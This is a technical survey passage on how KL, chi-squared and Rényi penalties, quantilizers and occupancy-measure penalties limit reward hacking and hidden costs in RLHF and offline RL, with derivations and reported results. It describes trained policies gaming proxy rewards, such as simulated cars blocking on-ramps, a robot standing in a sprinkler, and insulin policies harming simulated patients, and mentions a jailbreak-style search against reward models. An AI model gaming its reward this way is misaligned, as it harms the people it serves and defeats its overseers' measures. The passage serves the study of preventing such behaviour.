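Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α, explains the reversal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use it to study rewards with extreme values. In the notation above, it is

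D_α = ln(Σ π(a)·x(a)^(α − 1)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the maximum density ratio as α goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. The quantilizer's divergence is 2.30 at every order because all its actions have the same ratio. For exponential weighting, the divergence rises from 1.10 at order 1 to 1.92 at order 2, 2.49 at order 3 and 3.89 in the limit. By order 3, the quantilizer has the lower divergence, which is the correct ranking for this example.

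Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. A density-ratio cap of M therefore keeps the KL divergence at or below ln M and chi-squared at or below M − 1, but a limit on either divergence does not imply a useful cap on the density ratio.

The order also determines what designers must know about the cost. For any order α above 1, Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds the expected cost if the average of c^(α/(α − 1)) under D is known. This is the average squared cost for order 2, the average of c^1.5 for order 3, and the plain average as α goes to infinity. As α falls toward 1, the bound involves ever higher powers of the cost, which is consistent with KL requiring an exponential moment.

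### Budgets and penalties

A KL budget allows any policy whose divergence is below a fixed number, while a KL penalty at a fixed β leads to exponential weighting. If the reward is bounded, the earlier limit on that policy's density ratio, exp((r_max − r̄)/β), bounds the cost of the penalty's ideal solution using only the average cost. This bound exists because the proxy reward has a limited range, so at some ratio no available gain in reward is worth the additional penalty.

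Under a budget, exponential weighting also gives the best-scoring policy, but at whatever temperature uses up the budget. In the running example, a budget of 3.17 nats gives β = 0.05, and the policy takes the shortcut 35% of the time, at a density ratio of 350. If the shortcut were a thousand times rarer, the same budget would give β ≈ 0.021, and the policy would take the shortcut 10% of the time, at a ratio of about 104,000. With a penalty fixed at β = 0.05 instead, the policy would take the rarer shortcut only 0.05% of the time, at a ratio of 539.

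This distinction matters in practice because, as Kwa and colleagues note, RLHF developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The penalty then acts much like a budget, and the fixed cap no longer holds.

The cap also applies only to the exact optimum. If a policy's penalized score is δ below the optimum's, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is δ/β. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of 0.1 nats, which is enough for the rare-harm counterexample to apply again, with the optimal policy in place of D. Designers therefore can't infer that the cap holds from a training run that came close to the best score.

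Under a finite cap, the reward still determines where probability goes. *GARDO* (2025) points out that, in image-generating diffusion models, two samples that were equally likely before training differ in probability afterwards only because of the proxy reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The penalized solution multiplies D by one exponential factor for each part. Weakening the penalty makes both factors steeper, so designers can't strengthen the response to the true part alone. In a two-point example, RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward appeared predictive in training.

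Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general argument about automated checks that accept some wrong answers. Suppose a check accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and one wrong. The training record would look the same if the correct kind were wrong and the wrong kind correct. A method that uses only the policy and the check must therefore make the same update in both cases, and if that update reduces wrong answers in one case, it reduces correct answers in the other. No such method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without ever reducing correct answers. Moya et al. include regularization in this conclusion and propose adding audits that reveal whether some accepted answers are correct.

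The same limitation applies to a density-ratio cap, which can't distinguish the careful method from the shortcut.

### The direction of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version used so far, which many papers call reverse KL, averages ln(π(a)/D(a)) over the policy's actions. Forward KL averages ln(D(a)/π(a)) over the demonstrators' actions. Maximum-likelihood cloning minimizes forward KL because it maximizes the average log-probability the policy gives to the demonstrators' actions.

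Forward KL is infinite if the policy never takes some action that the demonstrators take. Any limit on forward KL would therefore exclude the quantilizer with q = 0.1, which never uses the ordinary method. It would also exclude a policy that never took the shortcut but otherwise copied the demonstrators.

Forward KL does little to stop a policy from adding harmful actions. A policy could copy the demonstrators half the time and take one fixed action the rest of the time. It would still take every demonstrated action at least half as often as they do, so its forward KL would be at most ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the fixed action is. If that action is the shortcut, the density ratio is about 500, and if it is outside the support, no cost bound exists.

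With a forward KL limit of 0.1 nats, the policy could take a one-in-a-million action about 9.5% of the time, and the expected cost would be about 95,000. Under the same limit on reverse KL, the expected cost would be 11,900, so reverse KL limits hidden costs better than forward KL.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

In the rare-harm counterexample, the KL limit stays fixed while the harmful action becomes rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result in which the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, as is common for incomes and financial returns.

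Their first theorem states that if a base distribution is heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. The proof raises the probability of values above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds about c or more to the mean however large t is, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

Suppose the base distribution exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Values above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion, and raising that probability to 1% adds more than 10 to the mean at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of values above a million, which are far rarer, to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

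Another theorem extends this to language models, where each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the true utility is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no KL divergence from the base model and no more true utility than it has. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

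The same mathematics applies to hidden costs. If the cost is heavy-tailed under D, any KL budget, however small, allows policies with arbitrarily high expected cost. If the cost is light-tailed, another theorem in the same paper shows that a KL budget limits the policy's expected cost, which approaches the demonstrators' as the budget goes to zero. Neither result depends on how cost and reward are related.

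The positive results about utility need stronger assumptions. If the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. This can fail if independence is weakened to require only that the error average zero at every level of utility. In one counterexample, the utility is normally distributed, and the error is large for outputs of middling utility and zero for all others. The highest proxy rewards then come from middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher rewards brings the expected utility back to the base average.

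They also study selection by a threshold, which accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds t and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This is a quantilizer whose q is the probability of exceeding t. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to its base value as t rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then gain no utility from its high proxy reward, and its cost bound would be too loose to help.

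Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards were heavy-tailed in two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for the Pythia-based model on random sequences and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous. Llama's texts are the more relevant test because developers don't start from a model that outputs random tokens.

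Sampling rarely reaches extreme values, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for jailbreaking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. Exploiting extreme outputs at low KL therefore did not work for these reward models.

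Kwa and colleagues caution that the low-KL policies in their theorems are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might not find them. They think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow large. Their measurements are also inconclusive, because they searched only a small part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof. The independence assumption also appears to fail in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing small reward models too far lowers true performance, which independent, light-tailed errors would not explain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

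A bounded proxy reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and with a fixed penalty it also gives the density-ratio cap derived earlier. Designers can bound the reward by clipping it, but this discards information when large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would then have no reason to distinguish large losses from enormous ones. Clipping the reward does not bound the hidden cost, but the density-ratio cap protects the designers even if that cost is heavy-tailed.

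Zhang and colleagues continue this work by replacing KL with a higher-order Rényi divergence. They assume that the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ, which allows heavy tails (θ below 1). They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence then keeps the expected reward finite where a KL limit may not. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher orders reduced extreme rewards and improved agreement between the proxy and a separate "gold" reward.

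Their assumption excludes power-law tails such as 1/t³, but Hölder's inequality still gives a bound if the required average is finite. A cost with a 1/t³ tail has a finite average square, so a chi-squared limit works. With a 1/t^1.5 tail, the average cost is finite but the average square is not, so a chi-squared limit fails in the same way as a KL limit. The density-ratio cap still works because it needs only a finite average cost.

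### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) turned chi-squared regularization into a practical training method for language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. DPO inverts the formula for exponential weighting to express an action's reward as β·ln x plus a constant, where x is the action's density ratio to the reference model. It then trains the policy, without a separate reward model, so that differences in β·ln x predict which response people preferred.

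Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces ln x with x + ln x. This corresponds to penalizing both KL and chi-squared divergence, with chi-squared defined as half the quantity used in this section. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero, where the inversion fails.

The mixed penalty discourages large density ratios much more strongly than KL does. The penalty for adding a little more probability to an action with density ratio x contains β·ln x under KL and β·(x + ln x) under the mixed penalty. When x rises from 10 to 1,000, the KL term increases by about 4.6β and the mixed term by about 995β. Huang and colleagues prove that the maximum density ratio of the ideal χPO policy is at most about 1 + R_max/β, where R_max is the largest reward, and that this bound is tight up to constant factors. The corresponding limit for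 KL is about exp(R_max/β).

In the running example, the exact solutions are as follows.

| β | Shortcut, KL penalty | Average proxy reward, KL penalty | Shortcut, mixed penalty | Average proxy reward, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.4% | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 35.0% | 0.87 | 0.8% | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.79 |

Comparing the KL and mixed penalties at the same β is somewhat unfair, since the mixed penalty is stronger and gives less reward. At β = 0.03, the mixed penalty gives a reward of 0.72, the same as the KL penalty at β = 0.1, but its maximum density ratio is 13 rather than 49. A quantilizer can reach the same reward with a ratio of 7.3, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers would suggest, but the mixed penalty achieves much of that reduction with a small change to an existing loss.

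Huang and colleagues were mainly concerned with errors in the learned reward, and they use the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the chi-squared cost bound. If the learned reward has a small average squared error on the reference model's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most proportional to the square root of the product of 1 + χ² and that squared error. More preference comparisons reduce the error, so a chi-squared penalty can be used to estimate how far to trust the reward. With this penalty, the number of comparisons needed to compete with a given good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for DPO it depends on how well they cover the worst-covered policy the network can represent.

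A small example shows how DPO and χPO differ. The reference model chooses a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The safe response has a reward of 1/2, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. There is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong about which is better. If β is at most 1/(2·ln n), DPO makes the wrong response at least as likely as the safe one. A larger β keeps the policy too close to the reference model. χPO gives the wrong response a probability of at most about 1/(β·n), and with β around 1/√n its loss relative to the safe response shrinks as 1/√n.

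In the example, as in the shortcut, a rare action has a misleadingly high score. More comparisons remove this error but not a hidden cost, so the chi-squared guarantee about learned rewards doesn't cover hidden costs. The cap on the density ratio does cover them if the trained policy is close enough to the ideal one to satisfy the cap.

Several earlier papers proposed adding a cloning term to DPO to protect against errors in the reward. Like other cloning losses, this term restricts forward KL. Huang and colleagues show that it does not provide the same guarantee unless the set of available policies meets a convexity condition that large language models do not satisfy.

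The experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarizing posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
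| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Each method did best with β = 0.05 and one pass, where the difference between them is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates a badly chosen β and longer training, while DPO almost completely fails under those conditions. This agrees with the theory, in which the density ratio grows exponentially with 1/β under KL but only linearly under the mixed penalty. The experiment covers one small model and one task, and the win rate measures summary quality, not any hidden cost.

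In a follow-up, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend DPO to data that also record how much better the preferred response was. They prove that adding chi-squared regularization makes their guarantee depend on coverage of the best policy instead of the worst-covered one, the same improvement as in χPO. But they noticed that the chi-squared term can make training numerically unstable. A likely cause is that the term contains the density ratio itself, which can be enormous for a long response even when its logarithm is moderate.

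## From single actions to whole trajectories

A long response can have an enormous density ratio because the ratios of its tokens multiply, and the same happens in any task with several steps. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Its probability is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each resulting state. The environment's probabilities are the same for the policy and the demonstrators, so they cancel in the ratio:

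P_π(τ)/P_D(τ) = π(a₁|h₁)/D(a₁|h₁) × … × π(a_T|h_T)/D(a_T|h_T).

Here τ is the trajectory, T is the number of steps, and h_t is the history up to and including the state at step t. Over 100 steps, a cap of 1.1 at each step permits a ratio of up to 1.1^100, or about 13,800. To keep the ratio of the whole trajectory at or below 10, the cap at each step would have to be about 1.023. A quantilizer with that cap could drop only the worst 2.3% of actions at each step.

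The figure of 13,800 applies to the most extreme trajectory, but more likely harms also become many times more frequent. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge for 100 steps, and at each step the demonstrators are equally likely to drift toward the edge or away from it. A policy that drifts toward the edge 55% of the time has a density ratio of at most 1.1 at every step. Suppose the robot falls if at least 70 of the 100 steps go toward the edge. It then falls in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts when it acts like the demonstrators and about 150 when it follows the policy, which is 39 times as often.

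### Selecting steps or whole attempts

If decisions don't affect one another, the density ratios can multiply across them without weakening the bound on expected cost. Taylor considered a series of independent decisions in which both the reward and the hidden cost add up. Quantilizing each decision with fraction q multiplies its expected cost by at most 1/q, so the expected total cost also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, however long the series is.

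The alternative is to quantilize whole attempts, ranked by total proxy reward. The table compares the two methods on a task that repeats the running example's choice 100 times independently.

| Policy | Total proxy reward | Total hidden cost | Largest trajectory ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 53 | 100 | 1 |
| Top tenth of whole attempts | about 55 | about 190 | 10 |
| Top tenth at each decision | 80 | 1,000 | 10^100 |

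Selecting at each decision earns far more reward, but its bound on expected harm depends on harm adding up across decisions. Suppose the damage occurs only when the robot takes the shortcut three times in a row. At any given point, the demonstrators do this with probability one in a billion and the stepwise quantilizer with probability one in a million, so the multiplier is 1,000 rather than 10. Selecting among whole attempts keeps the multiplier at 10 for any harm that depends on what happens during the attempt, including harms that require a particular combination of actions.

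Selecting whole attempts gains little in the table because good and bad decisions average out within each attempt. It gains more when demonstrators differ in skill, as real ones do. If a tenth of them always used the careful method, the top tenth of attempts would earn about 80 at a trajectory ratio of 10.

Even this guarantee covers only one attempt at a time. If a trading program quantilizes each day's trades separately, with q = 0.1, a harm that requires five unusual days in a row could become up to 100,000 times as likely.

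### Weights for trajectories and steps

Filters that keep the best recordings, like the one Carey used, give every step of a kept recording the same weight, including any mistakes. Advantage-weighted regression weights each step separately, so it wastes less data, and a good ending can count for a lot even if the recording began badly. But it limits only the ratios of single steps, and these multiply over a recording, so the ratio for the whole trajectory can still become large.

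Exponential weighting of whole recordings doesn't solve this. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so if the decisions are independent, weighting each recording by exp(total reward/β) gives the same ideal policy as weighting each decision by exp(reward/β). At β = 0.1, that policy still takes the shortcut 4.9% of the time at each decision.

The limit derived earlier for a single decision, exp((r_max − r̄)/β), still holds for a whole trajectory if r_max and r̄ are the highest and average total rewards. Over 100 decisions, the gap between them is 47 instead of 0.47, so the limit becomes e^470. Raising the temperature β to 10 would restore the original limit of about 110, but the policy would then barely differ from the demonstrators. Filtering by rank avoids this problem because keeping the top tenth of recordings gives each kept recording a ratio of 10, regardless of the task's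 length.

### When cloning preserves the cap

A filter caps the density ratio in the training data, but designers deploy a policy cloned from those data. Whether the cap also holds for the policy depends on what the policy can observe and how random the task is.

Let X(h) be the share of kept recordings that begin with history h, divided by the share of all recordings that do. An ideal clone that sees the whole history takes action a after h with the same frequency as in the kept recordings, so its density ratio at that step is X(h,a)/X(h).

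In a deterministic environment, the history and the action determine the next state, so X(h,a) equals X of the next history. The product of the step ratios is then

X(h₂)/X(h₁) × X(h₃)/X(h₂) × … × X(τ)/X(h_T) = X(τ)/X(h₁).

When the step ratios are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator. If every attempt starts in the same state, X(h₁) = 1 and only X(τ) remains, which is the trajectory's ratio in the filtered data. If the filter keeps a fraction q of the recordings, X(τ) is at most 1/q, even though individual steps may have large ratios.

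When starting states vary, designers have to filter the recordings from each one separately. Otherwise the filter keeps a larger share of the recordings with easy starts, while the deployed policy encounters hard starts as often as the demonstrators did. If hard starts make up half of all recordings but a tenth of the kept ones, X(h₁) = 0.2 and the ratio can reach five times the cap.

The cap on whole trajectories also depends on the clone having access to the history. Suppose a task offers a risky move twice, the demonstrators make it 1% of the time on each occasion, and the proxy reward is highest for making it exactly once. Keeping only the recordings with exactly one risky move retains 1.98% of the data, which caps the ratio of the clone's probability to the demonstrators' at about 50. A clone with memory makes the move exactly once. If the current state doesn't show whether the robot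 has already made the move, a clone without memory makes it half the time on each occasion. It then makes the move twice in a quarter of its attempts, compared with one in 10,000 for the demonstrators, so the ratio is 2,500.

### Two gambles

When outcomes depend on chance, the clone can exceed the cap even with perfect memory. The following example is a derivation, not an experiment. A task has two attempts. Demonstrators gamble on each attempt with probability 0.01, and a gamble wins 10% of the time. Designers clone only the trajectories with at least one win.

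A demonstrator wins each attempt with probability 0.001, so the filter keeps 1 − 0.999² = 0.1999% of the trajectories. The largest ratio in the filtered data is 1/0.001999, or about 500.

In these data, the first attempt is a gamble 50.5% of the time. If the first attempt is not a winning gamble, the second must be a gamble, because the trajectory would have stayed in the data only if the second attempt won. The clone therefore gambles on about half of its first attempts and always gambles again after a loss.

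| What happens | Demonstrators | Filtered data | Clone | Clone's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble wins | 0.1% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50 |
| First gamble loses, second wins | 0.0009% | 0.45% | 4.5% | 5,050 |
| Both gambles lose | 0.0081% | 0 | 40.9% | 5,050 |
| No gamble, then a win | 0.099% | 49.5% | 5.0% | 50 |
| No gamble, then a loss | 0.891% | 0 | 44.6% | 50 |

The clone loses both gambles in 41% of its attempts, although the filtered data contain no such trajectory. Its ratio on these trajectories is about 5,050, ten times the cap on the data. If hidden damage comes only from two losses in a row and averages 1 for the demonstrators, the clone's expected damage is about 5,050, not the 500 expected from the cap.

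The cancellation fails at the first loss. In the filtered data, only 0.9% of first gambles lose, because filtering usually removes trajectories with a loss there. In deployment, 90% of first gambles lose, about 101 times as often. The clone can copy the demonstrators' actions but not their lucky outcomes, and it keeps responding to losses as if a win were about to follow.

Return-conditioned learning can produce the same policy. It trains a network on all recordings, with each recording's return as an extra input, and sets that input to a high return in deployment. An ideal network conditioned on at least one win would give each action its probability among recordings with a win, which is the filtered distribution above, and would win 14.5% of the time. This conditioning works as intended if the actions determine the return, but in a stochastic environment it also selects actions that were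 followed by good luck.

Selecting demonstrators instead of recordings avoids the problem. Designers could rank demonstrators by their average return on one set of attempts and clone the best ones from a separate set. Luck in the first set can't affect which outcomes appear in the second, so the environment's probabilities stay the same and the cap still holds for a clone with memory. This method is closer to the theory in Carey, which treats whole policies as the actions, than to the experiments.

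### Counting visits to states

A cap on whole trajectories can be stricter than necessary when the hidden cost adds up over steps. The relevant quantity is then how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The occupancy measure records this:

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)].

The indicator 1(…) is 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later visits less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to 1. A policy's expected cost per step, discounted in the same way, is Σ μ_π(s,a)·c(s,a). The quantilizer's proof therefore applies with μ_π and μ_D in place of π and D, so if μ_π(s,a)/μ_D(s,a) is at most M, the policy's expected cost is at most M times that of the demonstrators.

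This ratio reflects the compounding that step ratios miss. In the ledge example, the policy's ratio at each step is at most 1.1, but its occupancy ratio is about 33 for the state reached when exactly 70 of 100 steps go toward the edge. However, the state must include whatever the harm depends on. If it omits a motor's temperature, for example, a limit on occupancy can't account for overheating.

Kosoy extends quantilization to tasks of this kind, known as finite Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An adversary assigns a non-negative penalty to each state, subject to a limit on the reference policy's average penalty. A quantilal policy maximizes the proxy reward minus η times the worst-case penalty, where η is the price of a unit of hidden cost. As with single actions, the adversary's best choice is to put the whole penalty on the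 state with the largest ratio, so the policy maximizes

average proxy reward − η · max_s μ_π(s)/μ_D(s).

The solution is no longer a simple top fraction, because a policy has to pass through some states to reach others and so can't visit states in arbitrary proportions. The policy may also need to choose actions at random, which an ordinary reward maximizer never has to do. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time when the discount is geometric, as above. The method needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which designers rarely have for a robot with cameras.

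### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) developed a method for larger tasks. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Their main theorem measures the gain in each reward over the base policy, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy that stays within the base policy's support,

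true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the chi-squared cost bound, to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain.

The same inequality shows that the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the policy's proxy gain is more than √(1 − ρ²) of the largest possible at that divergence. This share is 80% for ρ = 0.6 and 44% for ρ = 0.9. The authors also construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee.

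Correlation is a stronger assumption than a limit on the average cost. If the true reward in the running example is the proxy reward minus the hidden cost, their correlation is about −0.16, because the shortcut combines the best proxy reward with an enormous cost, so the theorem doesn't apply. But a sample of 1,000 recordings has a 37% chance of containing no shortcut, and designers who scored such a sample by both measures would find a correlation ρ of exactly 1. The theorem recommends a penalty proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so they would use no penalty.

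### Why a penalty at each step isn't enough

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing the divergence between action probabilities cannot give a similar guarantee. The result holds for every f-divergence (an average, under the base policy, of a convex function of the density ratio), including KL and chi-squared, no matter how the penalty is scaled.

In their counterexample, the proxy and the true reward rank two states in opposite order. The agent almost always starts in the truly better state and can move to the worse one, where it then stays. With γ = 0.99, the base policy moves with probability 1% at each step and spends about half its discounted time in each state. A policy that moves with probability 2% spends about two-thirds of its discounted time in the worse state, although its KL divergence from the base policy at each decision is only about 0.004 nats. In this construction,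 the divergence approaches zero as γ approaches 1, while the shift in discounted time stays about the same.

Their glucose-monitoring task shows the same effect. A policy doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. One trained policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

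The experiments cover four realistic settings and a small gridworld. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute times. Without regularization, the autonomous cars block on-ramps so that highway traffic moves faster. In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits their political cost. In the RLHF setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

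The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
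| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, changing what the penalty measures matters more than changing the divergence. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions raises the true reward from −73.4 to −48.9 under KL, and switching from KL to chi-squared adds only 1.3. In the gridworld, most of the gain requires both changes. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalties on actions make almost no difference relative to the base policy.

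The occupancy rows are for penalties on states and actions together. Penalties on states alone gave mixed results. The KL version had the best pandemic score of any regularized method, −10.24, but its traffic results varied enormously between runs. The chi-squared version scored −2.18 in the traffic task, barely better than the base policy.

The RLHF column has no occupancy figures because the two kinds of penalty coincide there. If a whole response counts as one action, the task has only one step. If each token counts as an action, the KL penalties still agree up to a constant factor, because appending a token is deterministic and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. A language model that writes without outside input therefore meets the conditions under which cloning preserves a trajectory cap, except that filtering must still be done separately for each prompt. Using tools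 or conversing with users can make outcomes random again.

These results support using occupancy penalties against several kinds of reward hacking, but they don't test a bound on harm. Each penalty strength was chosen using the true reward, which designers wouldn't have. A chi-squared penalty also doesn't limit the increase in rare harms to a fixed multiple, even when it applies to occupancy.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

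Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption but train against an adversary. Of all the reward functions that have correlation ρ with the proxy, the adversary picks the one on which the current policy does worst. In the same units as before, the policy's true gain is then

ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

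The main change is the subtraction inside the last square root. Part of the policy's departure from the base policy raises the proxy reward, and the correlation determines how much that part changes the true reward. The adversary can exploit only the rest. For ρ = 0.6, χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.8, this formula guarantees a true gain of 0.38 standard deviations, while the earlier theorem guarantees 0.33. Both guarantees become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), so the new formula guarantees improvement in the same cases as the earlier theorem.

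If the policy reaches a state-action pair that the base policy never reaches, the adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low, as with single actions outside the support. Liu and colleagues found that the method in *Correlated Proxies* still produced policies that reached such pairs. The method estimates the occupancy ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior, and adds a penalty that grows with the estimate. The original implementation gave the discriminator only a few updates per round, so its estimates were inaccurate. More thorough training greatly reduced visits to unfamiliar state-action pairs and improved worst-case performance.

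Their own method had the best worst-case reward in the comparisons and remained competitive on true reward. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. It did best when the adversary could use only those features, but did less well when the true reward included features missing from training. The authors tried several values of ρ and chose the one with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward but doesn't establish which worst case is realistic.

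The worst-case scores also exclude trajectories that reach states and actions the base policy never visited, although these trajectories matter most for a cost bound. The frequency of such visits is reported separately. A better discriminator also doesn't establish whether a policy satisfies a cap. The proven upper bound on the discriminator's average error shrinks at best with the inverse fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many samples, although the error itself may shrink faster. The bound also covers only the average over the base policy's behavior, and the largest errors may occur in states that the base policy almost never reaches.

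## Finite data, neural network policies and language models

The calculations so far mostly assume that designers know D exactly and that training reaches the ideal policy. In practice, designers have a finite set of recordings and a neural network that can represent only some policies. Either limitation can cause a policy to take actions that no demonstrator took, or to exceed a density-ratio cap that it appears to satisfy.

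### A Gaussian between two clusters

Suppose a robot has to drive around an obstacle. Half of the demonstrators steer about 10 degrees to the left and half about 10 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on each side. The robot hits the obstacle if it steers within 5 degrees of straight ahead, which the demonstrators do about 3 times in 10 million.

In many policies for continuous actions, the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian (normal) distribution in each state. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian for these recordings matches their mean and variance, so it is centered on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of about 10. A policy that samples from it steers into the obstacle 38% of the time, about 1.3 million times as often as the demonstrators. If a collision has a hidden cost of 1,000, the demonstrators' average cost is 0.0003 and the policy's is 381. A network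 trained on squared distance predicts only the mean, so it drives straight into the obstacle every time.

Reward weights help only if they nearly eliminate one of the clusters. The fitted Gaussian still hits the obstacle 29% of the time when the recordings on the right have 90% of the total weight, and 1.6% of the time when they have 99%.

The fitted Gaussian stretches over both clusters because maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL, which penalizes missing actions that are in the data far more than adding actions that are not. A single Gaussian cannot cover both clusters without also covering the gap between them.

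A mixture of two Gaussians would fit these recordings almost perfectly, and diffusion models can represent more complicated shapes. Larchenko's argument that reweighting keeps a robot's movements valid therefore depends on a network that can represent separate clusters.

### Weighted regression in practice

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of turning a learned value function into a policy. AWR clones the recorded actions with exponential weights. DDPG+BC adjusts the policy's average action to raise its estimated value and adds a cloning term. SfBC draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The experiments included 15,488 runs across eight environments and varied the amount of data for the value function and the policy separately.

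The table shows average scores for six of the 16 combinations of environment and value-learning method.

| Task | Value learning | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen manipulation | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| One-legged hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
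| Manipulation from camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or outperformed AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations. Its lead was largest on exploratory data, where good actions are rare. Park and colleagues advise against value-weighted cloning altogether and give three reasons for its weaker results.

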